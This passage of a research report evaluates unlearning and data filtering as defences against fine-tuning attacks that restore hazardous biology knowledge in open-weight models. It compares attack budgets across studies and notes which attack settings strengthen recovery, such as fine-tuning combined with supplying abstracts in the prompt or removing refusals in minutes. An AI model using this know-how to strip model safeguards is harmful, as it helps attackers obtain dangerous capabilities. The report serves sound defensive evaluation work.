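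He did come to agree on one point, that a version of UNDO using 10% of the compute could be a useful trial run before a developer commits to a full distillation.

Lee has since become more pessimistic than his critic. In a personal account, he argues that neural networks spread each capability across weights that also serve others, so the effort needed to remove one robustly must be proportional to how much of the network has to change. He suspects that no low-effort method will work against a determined attacker. He also stresses that damage is necessary but not sufficient, since the capability may survive it. His experiments support the narrower claim that matching outputs doesn't remove knowledge. They tested a handful of methods on two broad skills, and a single fact may be confined to fewer weights than Korean. In a comment on the forum post, one author also distinguishes facts from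 broad skills, and names factual recall as an ideal target for selective noise.

### When the reference model is missing or mismatched

Lee and colleagues could train reference models because those models were tiny. An exact reference model for Gemma-2-2B would require repeating a pretraining run of two trillion tokens, and they don't report one. The WMDP results therefore show that UNDO slowed relearning, but not how much of the accuracy after an attack came from new learning. The attack text included the forget set and questions and answers generated from it, so it could well have taught the model something new. Other researchers have since trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, but these are still far smaller than the largest models in use.

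A reference model trained on different data is also an imperfect match. The one for language was trained on half as many tokens as the original, all of them English. If it is worse at learning in general, it will learn Korean more slowly, and an unlearned model will seem to retain more Korean than it does. A reference model that learns unusually well would instead make retained knowledge harder to detect.

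The problem is harder for hazardous biology. A filter strict enough to remove everything about dangerous pathogens will probably also remove a lot of ordinary virology. An unlearned model that kept its ordinary virology would then learn the dangerous material faster than the reference model, and a tester would wrongly count that as a failure to forget. A looser filter leaves some hazardous material in the training data, and the reference model relearns it too easily.

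A tester who can't build an exactly matched comparison model could use two imperfect ones, one trained on strictly filtered data and the other on loosely filtered data. If the unlearned model relearns faster than both, it almost certainly kept some of the knowledge. If its speed falls between theirs, the result is inconclusive.

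## Ten thousand steps against models trained on filtered data

Lee and colleagues could only build tiny reference models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove biology related to weapons, using one strict filter and one looser one. They treat filtering as a defence in its own right. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights could leave the hazardous text out of pretraining, so the model has nothing to unlearn later.

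An attacker has to teach the material to a model trained on filtered data, rather than restore knowledge the model already had. The team therefore ran an attack of up to 10,000 steps, much longer than is usual in this field.

### Leaving the text out

The filters use a list of 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers. The strict filter removes every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The looser filter does the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier reviews the flagged documents and keeps many of them. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those given filtered data trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

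WMDP's biology questions turned out to be easy to guess. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, and three language models all answered 32% correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two subsets. One keeps the 868 questions that the three models couldn't all guess. The other has 1,076 questions, and the tested model scores each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. Random guessing gives 25% on both. These are the accuracies before any attack, in percent:

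| | Hard-to-guess questions | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Looser filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains LoRA adapters to scramble the model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. A second version also trains the model to withstand adversarial perturbations of those activations. The team left out TAR because it needs a lot of compute and is hard to run reliably.

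### The attack

The attacker trained twice through WMDP's whole biology forget set, 24,453 scientific papers split into about 80,000 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. In batches of 16, this took 10,000 steps and processed about 305 million tokens. The learning rate was constant at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The team attacked each model four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, and reported the average.

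One run processed nine times as many tokens as the hypothetical 1,000-step attack in the first section. Its 305 million tokens were still about 0.055% of the 550 billion used to pretrain the model. A run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which is about 0.2% of the roughly 15,600 H100 chip-hours used for pretraining. The share of chip-hours is about four times the share of tokens because the attack processed fewer tokens per chip-hour.

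The forget set includes papers that experts used to write the WMDP questions, so a filtered model's score could rise entirely because the model learns new material during the attack. The attack therefore mainly measures how much training an attacker with access to such papers would need.

### What came back

EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, reports in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that with circuit breaking, scores quickly returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved under attack, but after 10,000 steps they were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model.

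EleutherAI calls a filtered model tamper-resistant if its WMDP score stays below the unfiltered model's. The filtered models did learn hazardous biology during the attack, but not enough to match the unfiltered model. The group therefore chose the term "resistance" over "robustness", and it doesn't expect filtering to withstand training on unlimited amounts of high-quality text.

That standard depends on how well the unfiltered model scored. O'Brien and colleagues stopped its pretraining soon after it passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, to save compute for other experiments. On the hard-to-guess questions it scores 43%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 65%. A filtered model that reached 42% on those questions would meet the definition without having resisted in any useful sense.

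The second attack used the same settings on Wikipedia articles from WikiText. Circuit breaking again failed rapidly, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the filtered models act as reference models, almost all of what the circuit-broken models regained must have been in their weights already.

A different attack shows why such a comparison is needed. Without changing the weights, the team searched for a perturbation to the model's activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly. This was surprisingly effective on the filtered models when the prompt listed all four options, but not when each answer was scored separately. A model can't learn virology from 32 questions, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

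### Fine-tuning with the answer in the prompt

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. To test this, the team had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. Each model answered the questions once from memory and once with the relevant abstract provided.

The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when given it. Filtering had removed facts about pathogens but not the ability to read a scientific abstract. Circuit-broken models did much worse than the filtered models when given the abstract, because circuit breaking also interferes with reading about the subject.

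The two defences therefore cover each other's weaknesses, and the team combined them. But none of the defences held when the attacker fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts in the prompt. Fine-tuning probably removed the circuit breaking, and the abstracts then provided the information that the filter had kept out of the training data.

How worrying this is depends on where the abstract comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it without the model. Their test also assumes perfect retrieval, since the prompt always contains the passage with the answer. Still, a model that can explain and connect technical papers might help somebody who can find them but not understand them. An attacker budget that counts only training text would leave out the papers supplied in the prompt.

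### Long in steps, narrow in search

O'Brien and colleagues used four runs of 10,000 steps each, though the same total could have covered forty different trials of 1,000 steps. Long runs suit the defence they were testing, which filters the knowledge out of the training data. The danger with such a model is that it will learn the knowledge from enough text, and a short attack can't show that. A wide search matters most when the knowledge is still in the model but suppressed, because one unusual setting could bring it all back at once.

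How fast a model learns from text also depends on the settings, however, and the reported attack tried only one learning rate and one batch size. The team says it did its best to tune its attacks, and that any such test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do. Several variations that mattered in earlier tests are missing from the results:

- LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same learning rate, which is probably too low for LoRA, so the two LoRA runs may have been weak and pulled the average down.
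- The description of the main attack mentions no warm-up, which was what broke TAR. In an appendix on models that had also trained on false biology, the team reports that warm-up made the attacks more stable and slightly more successful.
- All the attack text was scientific prose. Deeb and Roger's attacks recovered the most with multiple-choice questions.

The team tried mixing WikiText into the hazardous papers and found it didn't help. Running forty trials at full length would have taken 1,360 chip-hours, or almost 9% of the chip-hours used to pretrain the model. A tester could use less compute by searching with short runs and repeating only the best few at full length, although the settings that work best after 500 steps may not work best after 10,000.

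*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more fundamental reason to distrust a single setting. Models with different weights can give identical outputs. For example, multiplying one set of weights by a number and dividing another by the same number can leave every output unchanged but change how far each fine-tuning step moves the model. This rescaling needs no data or training.

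They rescaled the published Deep Ignorance models and attacked them for 293 steps, with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy after the attack and the median number of steps training accuracy took to reach 60%.

| | Accuracy on training material | Accuracy on held-out material | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Strict filter, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
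| Strict filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is just an artefact of how the weights were written. The last row supports part of this conclusion, because it shows that an unfiltered model that has kept all its hazardous biology knowledge can look as resistant as a filtered one. Slow relearning in a short attack therefore doesn't show that a model lacks any of that knowledge.

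Their conclusion goes too far. Rescaling closed the gap on the material the model was training on, but the filtered model was still six points behind on held-out material, which is the better measure of what it knows. The six-point gap is uncertain, given three runs and this much variation. They also rescaled the filtered model in a way that helped it but left the unfiltered one as published. A fair comparison would require searching for the best version of both. Their mathematical result on rescaling applies to plain gradient descent, and other optimizers need a separate analysis. A 293-step attack also doesn't show what would happen after 10,000 steps.

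The WikiText result is also hard to explain by rescaling, which might change how fast a model learns from Wikipedia but can't add facts about pathogens to articles that lack them.

### How large earlier attacks were

O'Brien and colleagues compare their attack with those in ten earlier papers that tried to draw hazardous biology knowledge out of models with more than a billion parameters. This report has not yet mentioned three of these papers, by teams led by Sheshadri, Che and Muhamed. The last column below, added to the original table, gives the number of training sequences processed (steps multiplied by batch size).

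| Paper | Most examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Sequences, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues (TAR) | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
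| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The attacks range from 8 to 10,000 steps. Łucki and colleagues' attack is the second longest, with 3,000 steps, six times as many as TAR's 500. But it used one example per step, while TAR's used up to 128, so TAR's attack could have used 21 times as many sequences. Ranked by sequences, Łucki and colleagues' attack is seventh.

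Comparing attacks by number of sequences can also mislead, because sequences differ in length. Deeb and Roger's attack processed twice as many sequences as Łucki and colleagues' attack, but its sequences were exam questions of perhaps 100 tokens, while Łucki and colleagues used passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Measured in tokens, Łucki and colleagues' attack may be about five times as large.

How much larger O'Brien and colleagues' attack is than the re-test of TAR also depends on the unit. It is ten times as large in steps, 2.5 times as large in sequences and about 16 times as large in tokens, if the re-test's 1,000 steps used about 19 million tokens, as Qi and colleagues' compute estimate implies. Lee and colleagues' attacks on tiny models ran for only 500 steps but were larger as a share of pretraining, at 0.4% or 2% per trial against 0.055% for O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

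The products in the last column are upper bounds because the table lists each maximum separately, and a paper's largest batch may not have been used in its longest run. For nine of the eleven papers (all except TAR and its re-test), the product equals a whole number of passes through the examples, allowing for part-filled batches, so the three figures probably describe one real run.

Some rows also leave out larger attacks. Hu and colleagues trained for up to 1,600 steps in their Harry Potter experiment, but the table includes only their attack on hazardous biology. The figures for Fan and colleagues are much smaller than the attacks in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, so that row probably refers to another paper. For TAR, the table gives the 500 steps of the revised version, but the original claim was resistance to 5,000. If that attack used batches of 64, it processed 320,000 sequences,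 twice as many as in O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

The table records how long testers trained, which may be longer than they needed to. Łucki and colleagues ran one attack for 3,000 steps, but 30 steps of training on ordinary biology had already undone RMU. A small step count is a weakness in a paper that claims its defence held, but in a paper that broke a defence it shows that little training was needed.

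The University of Oxford (2025), where some of the researchers work, announced that filtering was "over ten times more effective" than the best earlier methods. The paper claims only that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the other defences. This figure compares the point at which one defence broke with the point at which testing of the filtered models stopped, and it doesn't measure how much less dangerous the filtered models are.

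### Are 10,000 steps enough?

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms. They argue that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the code, skill and hardware for more, and that a few thousand extra steps cost very little. They hope that the difficulty of getting good data will limit attackers. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that good attack text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

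Data is a more plausible limit on an attacker than steps, but the $200,000 estimate is rough. That sum also paid for the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. But WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in, and text that really explained how to make a weapon would be much harder to assemble. The team admits that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such text relates to how much a model learns from it.

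If data limits the attack, testers could attack the filtered models with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 papers, run a proper hyperparameter search at each size, and report how the score rises. The 10,000-step attack uses the whole collection, so it can't measure how well filtering works against an attacker with only a few dozen good papers, who is the one the defence is most likely to stop.

### A budget set by what an actor could afford

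A tester can also start with a particular kind of attacker and ask what that attacker could pay for. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, its 2025 open model. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning could bring it to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

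Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the attacker they had in mind:

| Resource | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Compute | A high budget, for example a seven-figure sum in dollars for processor time |
| Skill | Technical expertise and knowledge of machine learning |
| Software | Strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers |
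| Data | The ability to collect specialised text and tasks |
| Limit | Unable to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch |

OpenAI wanted to know how capable the model could become, not whether lost knowledge would return, so this was not an unlearning test. The team trained the model to stop refusing, then to do well at biology with a web browser and at cybersecurity contests with a terminal. The biology material included the WMDP questions, so the team had to measure progress with other tests.

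The fine-tuned model was one point ahead of o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, on one of the four internal biology tests and behind it on the other three. The two were about equal on average on outside biology tests. In cybersecurity, training improved the score on professional-level contests slightly, within the margin of error, and other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four points. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High capability, and these results contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss.

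This kind of budget has a clear justification, which step counts usually lack. It covers skill and data as well as compute, and lets attackers change their approach as they learn what works. But outsiders can't easily check or repeat the attack. O'Brien and colleagues call it extensive but note that Wallace's team did not report the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps, so the attack has no row in their table. Wallace's paper does say that the cybersecurity training used 264 contest problems. It also has a graph of the biology score rising during training, with an axis that is "linear in the number of steps" but has no stated scale.

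The paper also doesn't report how much of the assumed budget the team spent. A seven-figure sum could be one million dollars or nearly ten. If the runs cost far less, the result applies to an attacker with a smaller budget than the one in the threat model.

Whether the same sum is a realistic attack budget also depends on the model. A compute contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*. The attacker whom Wallace and colleagues describe could pay for all of that twice, and so would not need to download a filtered model of that size. Such a budget makes sense for gpt-oss only on the assumption that the attacker cannot build an equivalent model.

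METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the plan and asked OpenAI to spell out its assumptions about compute, expertise and data. OpenAI did so, but its definition of the actor excludes those with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Somebody with very little money could then start from those weights.

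Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't continue pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's training data. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar attack for 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, but *Deep Ignorance* doesn't test reinforcement learning or an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

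Wallace and colleagues doubt that more biology text would have helped much. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction. But a model can still learn many facts from the remaining half, so this comparison is weak evidence about what an attacker could gain by restoring documents that a filter had removed completely.

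The verdict depends on where the threshold for "High" lies. METR had asked for clear criteria and judged that OpenAI only partly addressed the request. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model was no better than o3 overall, but not how much more capable an attacker would have had to make it to reach "High".

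## The cost of recovery compared with the cost of learning from scratch

The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* processed 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining had. That sounds tiny, but pretraining teaches a model everything it knows, and an attacker wants only one piece of it. A tester can compare the cost of an attack with any of these:

- the whole pretraining run
- the training that a model of the same size would need to learn the same skill from random weights
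- the training that a reference model would need to learn it, having already learned everything else.

In a hypothetical example, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens has two unlearned versions, A and B. An attack restores A to 60% on a test of hazardous knowledge after 2 million tokens, and B after 30 million. A reference model under the same attack reaches 60% after 40 million tokens. A model trained from random weights passes 60% after 20 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

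| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to recover | 2 million | 30 million |
| Share of pretraining | 0.0001% | 0.0015% |
| Share of learning from scratch | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| Share of the reference model's cost | 5% | 75% |

Both attacks use such a small share of pretraining compute that anyone who can fine-tune a model can run them. The comparison with the reference model shows that unlearning mostly worked for B, because a model that had never learned the material would need only slightly more compute than B to learn it. A still had most of the knowledge. The comparison with learning from scratch does not show this difference, because starting from either version saves the attacker more than 99.8% of the compute.

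The saving splits into two factors:

scratch ÷ recovery = (scratch ÷ reference) × (reference ÷ recovery)

This ratio is 10,000 (500 × 20) for A and about 667 (500 × 1.33) for B. General ability reduces the attacker's work by a factor of 500, since a model that reads English and knows ordinary biology learns a new branch of biology quickly. The remaining factors of 20 and 1.33 come from hidden knowledge, which is all that unlearning is supposed to remove. Mitchell and colleagues compare the published model with a random one, so their measure includes the effects of both general ability and hidden knowledge.

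### A large slowdown and a short attack

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested three ways to filter medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medical knowledge as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, which models this small can hardly show. The first method drops whole documents that a classifier labels medical. The second, loss masking, keeps the documents but doesn't train the model to predict the medical words. The third, removal, replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model neither reads them nor learns to predict them.

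The compute slowdown from filtering is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was around 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with removal. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

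The exact slowdown is uncertain. The models were trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the 61-million-parameter one. A 7,000-fold slowdown would therefore require either using an even smaller unfiltered model or extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) fine-tuned the filtered models on PubMed papers until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. They report that this took less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, and that the share fell as the models grew.

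The two results are consistent because the slowdown measures how little medicine the model knows before the attack, while the 0.2% measures how fast it learns. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model was trained on about 36 billion tokens, so 0.2% is about 73 million tokens. Training on that many takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, slightly less than a 1,000-step attack in the re-test of TAR. Rathi and Radford suggest that training withheld material back into a model would still be quite expensive for an adversary, but that is hard to believe at this scale.

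An attack can still need more compute on a larger model, even if it uses a smaller share of the pretraining data. The pretraining data grew about thirtyfold between the smallest and the largest model. If the share fell by less than that, the attack on the largest model needed more tokens. Each token also took thirty times as much compute.

The attack's target may also have been too easy to reach, because the unfiltered model doesn't seem to have had any extra training on PubMed papers. The attack text and the medical test text both came from PubMed, so a filtered model could close part of the gap by learning how these papers are written. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by giving the original model the same training as the unlearned one.

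On the other hand, the attack could have been stronger. The team searched learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and the highest rate worked best for two of the six model sizes. The best rate for every size was at least 3 × 10⁻⁴, fifteen times the only rate reported in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models usually need lower rates, so this doesn't show that the *Deep Ignorance* attack was badly tuned, but it's a good reason to try higher rates.

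Rathi and Radford also applied RMU to unfiltered models and attacked the resulting models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered one. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with removal needed 13 times as many. The RMU model's loss started three times as high as the removal model's but dropped steeply within a couple of steps.

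Depending on which filtered model is used as the reference, the knowledge that RMU left behind reduced the attacker's work by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The lowest figure is probably too low, because the document-filtered model was still trained on a good deal of medical text. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and the filter dropped just 18%. The highest figure may overstate the hidden medical knowledge, because the removal model also had to learn the words themselves. All three comparisons indicate that RMU left some knowledge behind, and the RMU models lost robustness faster than the filtered models as model size increased.

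### Withholding a skill and giving it back

Marosi and Antal measured how much training a model's general ability saves an attacker. Their main experiment uses models that learn chess by predicting the next move in recorded games. On about 7% of boards, the player to move is in check. They left the replies to check in the games but didn't train the models to predict them. They then began training on those replies too, and counted the tokens until a model put 60% of its probability on legal moves when in check.

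Recovery from the most advanced checkpoint of each training run took at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a model of the same size needed to learn from random weights. A model with 64 million parameters recovered in about two steps, or 270,000 tokens, compared with 110 million tokens from scratch.

Those figures leave out 50 preparatory steps. The saved checkpoints held only the weights, so the team had to rebuild the optimizer's running averages and raise the learning rate gradually before training on the replies to check again. With these steps included, the figures rise to 3.1–7.5%. Someone who downloads published weights usually doesn't get the optimizer's averages either. But the preparatory steps use none of the withheld data, so the lower range better estimates how much data an attacker needs, and the higher range is closer to the compute needed.

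Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games in which no check ever occurs. When these models met a check for the first time, they ranked the player's move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for normally trained models. They had already learned much of the skill of replying to check from games without one, and mainly lacked the rule that other moves are illegal.

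To separate this partial knowledge from a general ability to learn, the team created a control rule that relabels the moves with one fixed permutation, so the model must always predict the same substitute for a given correct move. Starting from random weights, learning either rule took nearly the same number of tokens, within a factor of 1.06. Starting from the trained checkpoints, learning the permuted rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as learning the true one.

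In the smallest models in these attacks, with 9.7 million parameters, learning the true rule from the latest checkpoint took 0.79% of the tokens needed to learn from scratch. The permuted rule took 12.7 times as many, or about 10%. General ability therefore reduced the tokens needed for even an arbitrary rule by a factor of about ten, and partial knowledge of check reduced them by a further factor of 12.7 for the true rule. The control may exaggerate the second factor, because the models already tended towards the true replies and had to lose that tendency first.

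The paper also has a formula for how far a withheld skill lags. If training keeps a fraction f of the skill's examples, then at the same level of general progress

odds of a legal reply = odds with all the examples × (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

where τ is what the rest of the data teaches, relative to what the skill's own examples add. In chess τ fell from about 0.155 to 0.0145 as the models improved. With no examples kept, the odds were therefore about a seventh of a normal model's early in training and a seventieth later on. This would explain why the slowdown in the medical experiment grew with scale. The formula predicted the chess results closely without any fitted parameters, but most of the other skills needed fitted ones.

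While the gap widens, closing it gets cheaper. Let s be the head start, meaning how far a normally trained model at the same stage is already past the target, measured in the natural logarithm of the odds. Across chess, web text and written chemical structures, the cost as a share of learning from scratch was roughly

cost ≈ 10^(−0.53 − 0.97s)

for s of zero or more. That gives 30% with no head start, 3.2% at s = 1 and 0.34% at s = 2. The fall was slower for chemical structures, about fourfold per unit instead of tenfold.

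A model's score before the attack barely predicted how much training the attack would need. Among models that scored near the bottom, the score correctly predicted which of two models would need more training 53% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Head start predicted this correctly for 85% of pairs. Two filtered models can both score at chance on a hazardous-knowledge test even though one needs ten times as much training as the other to learn the material.

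Leaks also affect how much training is needed afterwards. Chess models that had kept 3% of the replies to check needed only a quarter as much as models that had kept none.

### Capitals and Rust

In one experiment from a study of models with up to 7 billion parameters, Marosi and Antal withheld the names of countries' capitals and reintroduced them at six points in training, for two random seeds. From the last point, the models reached the target with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens needed from scratch. From the two points before that, they needed 11–22%, and runs from the three earliest points ended at about 36% without reaching the target. From the last point, learning a scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one, compared with only 1.3 times as many from scratch. So by then the model had learned a lot about which city goes with which country without training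 on the answers.

In the other experiment, the team filtered out documents about Rust, a programming language, until 3% of their usual share remained. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. The team then continued training on unfiltered text.

| Share of the gap closed | Tokens after filtering ended | Tokens from scratch | Ratio | Ratio of Rust tokens, counting leaks |
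|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 450 million | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 1.20 billion | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 2.59 billion | 13% | 18% |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to treat this model as one that never learned Rust. Before the filter was removed, the model had trained on about 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter missed. Ordinary text is about 0.2% Rust, so the 9.4 million tokens that closed half the gap contained only about 21,000 more. Most of the Rust the model had trained on by then was therefore text the filter had missed.

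The comparison also depends on how recovery is measured. The team had the models write Rust functions and checked whether they compiled. At the start, 18% of the filtered model's functions compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After 63 million tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in word prediction, but only 17% of its functions compiled. That rate reached 37% after 500 million tokens. A tester who measured only word prediction would have concluded that the model had mostly recovered before its code compiled any more often.

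Marosi and Antal contrast those 500 million tokens, 13% of their model's training total, with the 0.055% used in *Deep Ignorance*. The *Deep Ignorance* attack processed 305 million tokens, more than half as many, even though its percentage is over 200 times smaller. The percentages differ because Marosi and Antal's 7-billion-parameter model had trained on just 3.9 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. The *Deep Ignorance* attacker also trained only on hazardous papers, whereas 500 million tokens of ordinary text contain about 1.1 million tokens of Rust. These percentages can't show whether the filtered biology models would have recovered with a larger budget, which is still an open question.

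### Never taught or unlearned

To compare filtering with unlearning, Marosi and Antal removed a skill from models that had learned it. In chess, they did this by continuing training without the skill's examples for a shorter or longer time, by gradient ascent, or by a method much like RMU. They then trained these models on the examples again and compared the training they needed with that needed by models that had never trained on the examples. In the main comparison, they counted the never-taught model's tokens only from the point where it matched the unlearned model's starting score, because a model that starts from a higher score has less left to learn.

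In chess, models never taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had lost it needed to recover it. This is strong evidence that removal left most of the underlying mechanism in place. Both kinds of model started from the same score, so the score didn't measure this difference. Stopping training on a skill also left the mechanism in place, so the problem isn't limited to methods designed for unlearning.

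For chemical structures, where the skill was closing rings of atoms correctly, the ratio ranged from 4 to 11, which supports the same conclusion. Each ratio is accurate only to within a factor of about 1.5, because the models that had lost the skill regained it in one to three steps.

In web text, where the skill was subject-verb agreement (such as choosing between "is" and "are"), the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7. The unlearned models still scored 0.61 to 0.74 on this two-way choice, while the never-taught ones scored about 0.50, which is chance. Unlearning had visibly left part of the skill, and the ratio excludes that part because both models start from the same score. The low ratio therefore means that there was little hidden knowledge beyond what the scores already showed, not that the knowledge was gone.

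Even a true ratio of 1 would mean only that an unlearned model was as hard to teach as a never-taught one. In the agreement experiment, the never-taught models used 1.8–2.6% of the tokens needed to learn the skill from scratch.

The clearest sign of hidden knowledge came from resuming training on chess games that contained no replies to check. Models unlearned by gradient ascent regained most of their skill at replying to check within 12 steps, putting 81–91% of the relevant probability on legal moves. Models that had never been taught the skill moved by less than three points after the same training. An attacker could therefore have recovered the skill without any examples of it.

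These results cover only narrow skills in models of at most 300 million parameters, and chess rules are more regular than facts about pathogens. Still, the large ratios are consistent with the medical experiment, in which every filtered model relearned more slowly than the RMU model.

### As expensive as building it anew

Mitchell and colleagues' standard requires only that recovering the knowledge take as many resources as learning it from scratch. The standard is appealing, but it depends heavily on what "from scratch" means.

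If learning from scratch means starting from random weights, even perfect unlearning usually fails to make recovery as hard, because a useful model is good at learning and removing one subject doesn't change that. A chess model that had never trained on replies to check could learn them with less than 1% of the data needed from scratch, and an arbitrary rule took about 10%. A developer who wants recovery to be as hard as learning from random weights has to make the model hard to train on anything.

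*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tests a "locked" model that people can run but can't easily fine-tune. In one experiment, the locked model and an ordinary one each trained for 5,000 steps on the same small slice of Wikipedia text, repeated as needed. The ordinary model matched the locked model's best result with 3.0 times fewer tokens when the slice had 1 million tokens, and 8.3 times fewer when it had 5 million. In elapsed time, it was 66 and 181 times faster. The lock is a modest obstacle in tokens but a serious one in time, because the locked model took about 22 times as long to train on each token. Even a 181-fold increase would raise the first section's 1,000-step attack from 0.0016% to only 0.3% of pretraining.

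If "anew" means teaching a reference model, the standard is achievable, and meeting it is good evidence that the knowledge is gone but not that the model is safe. In the invented case above, version B comes close to the standard because recovery takes 30 million tokens and teaching the reference model takes 40 million. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, that is about 3.3 and 4.5 chip-hours. Fully meeting the standard would therefore add only about an hour on a rented chip, which wouldn't deter anyone planning a biological attack.

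Recovery and learning from scratch can also require different data, even when they take equal compute. An attacker without dangerous papers can't teach a reference model the dangerous knowledge with any amount of compute, but might restore it in an unlearned model by training on ordinary biology or on data with no biology. The published weights offer no advantage only if recovery takes as much data and expertise as learning from scratch, in addition to as much compute.

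Then there are the attacker's other options. What a release saves an attacker is

saving = cost of the cheapest alternative − cost of recovery from this model

or zero if that is negative. Suppose that another open model of similar ability knows the same biology and has only been trained to refuse. Removing the refusals took Hossain and colleagues a few minutes per trial. In that case even perfect unlearning of the new model protects nobody, and bad unlearning adds no danger. This is a fair point for a single developer, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one decides what attackers can get.

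The formula doesn't work for the most capable open model, because an attacker who starts from a weaker one may never reach the same level, however long they train it. There is then no alternative cost to subtract, so the developer has to compare what the attacked models can do, as OpenAI did when it compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3.

### How a budget ages

Training gets cheaper over time while published weights stay the same, so an attack budget set in dollars allows a stronger attack each year. If the price of a given amount of training halved every year, an attack that costs $8,000 today would cost $1,000 in three years, and $8,000 would buy eight times as many steps. A developer who had shown that a defence survives 10,000 steps, because that was all an attacker could afford, would then need to know whether it survives 80,000.

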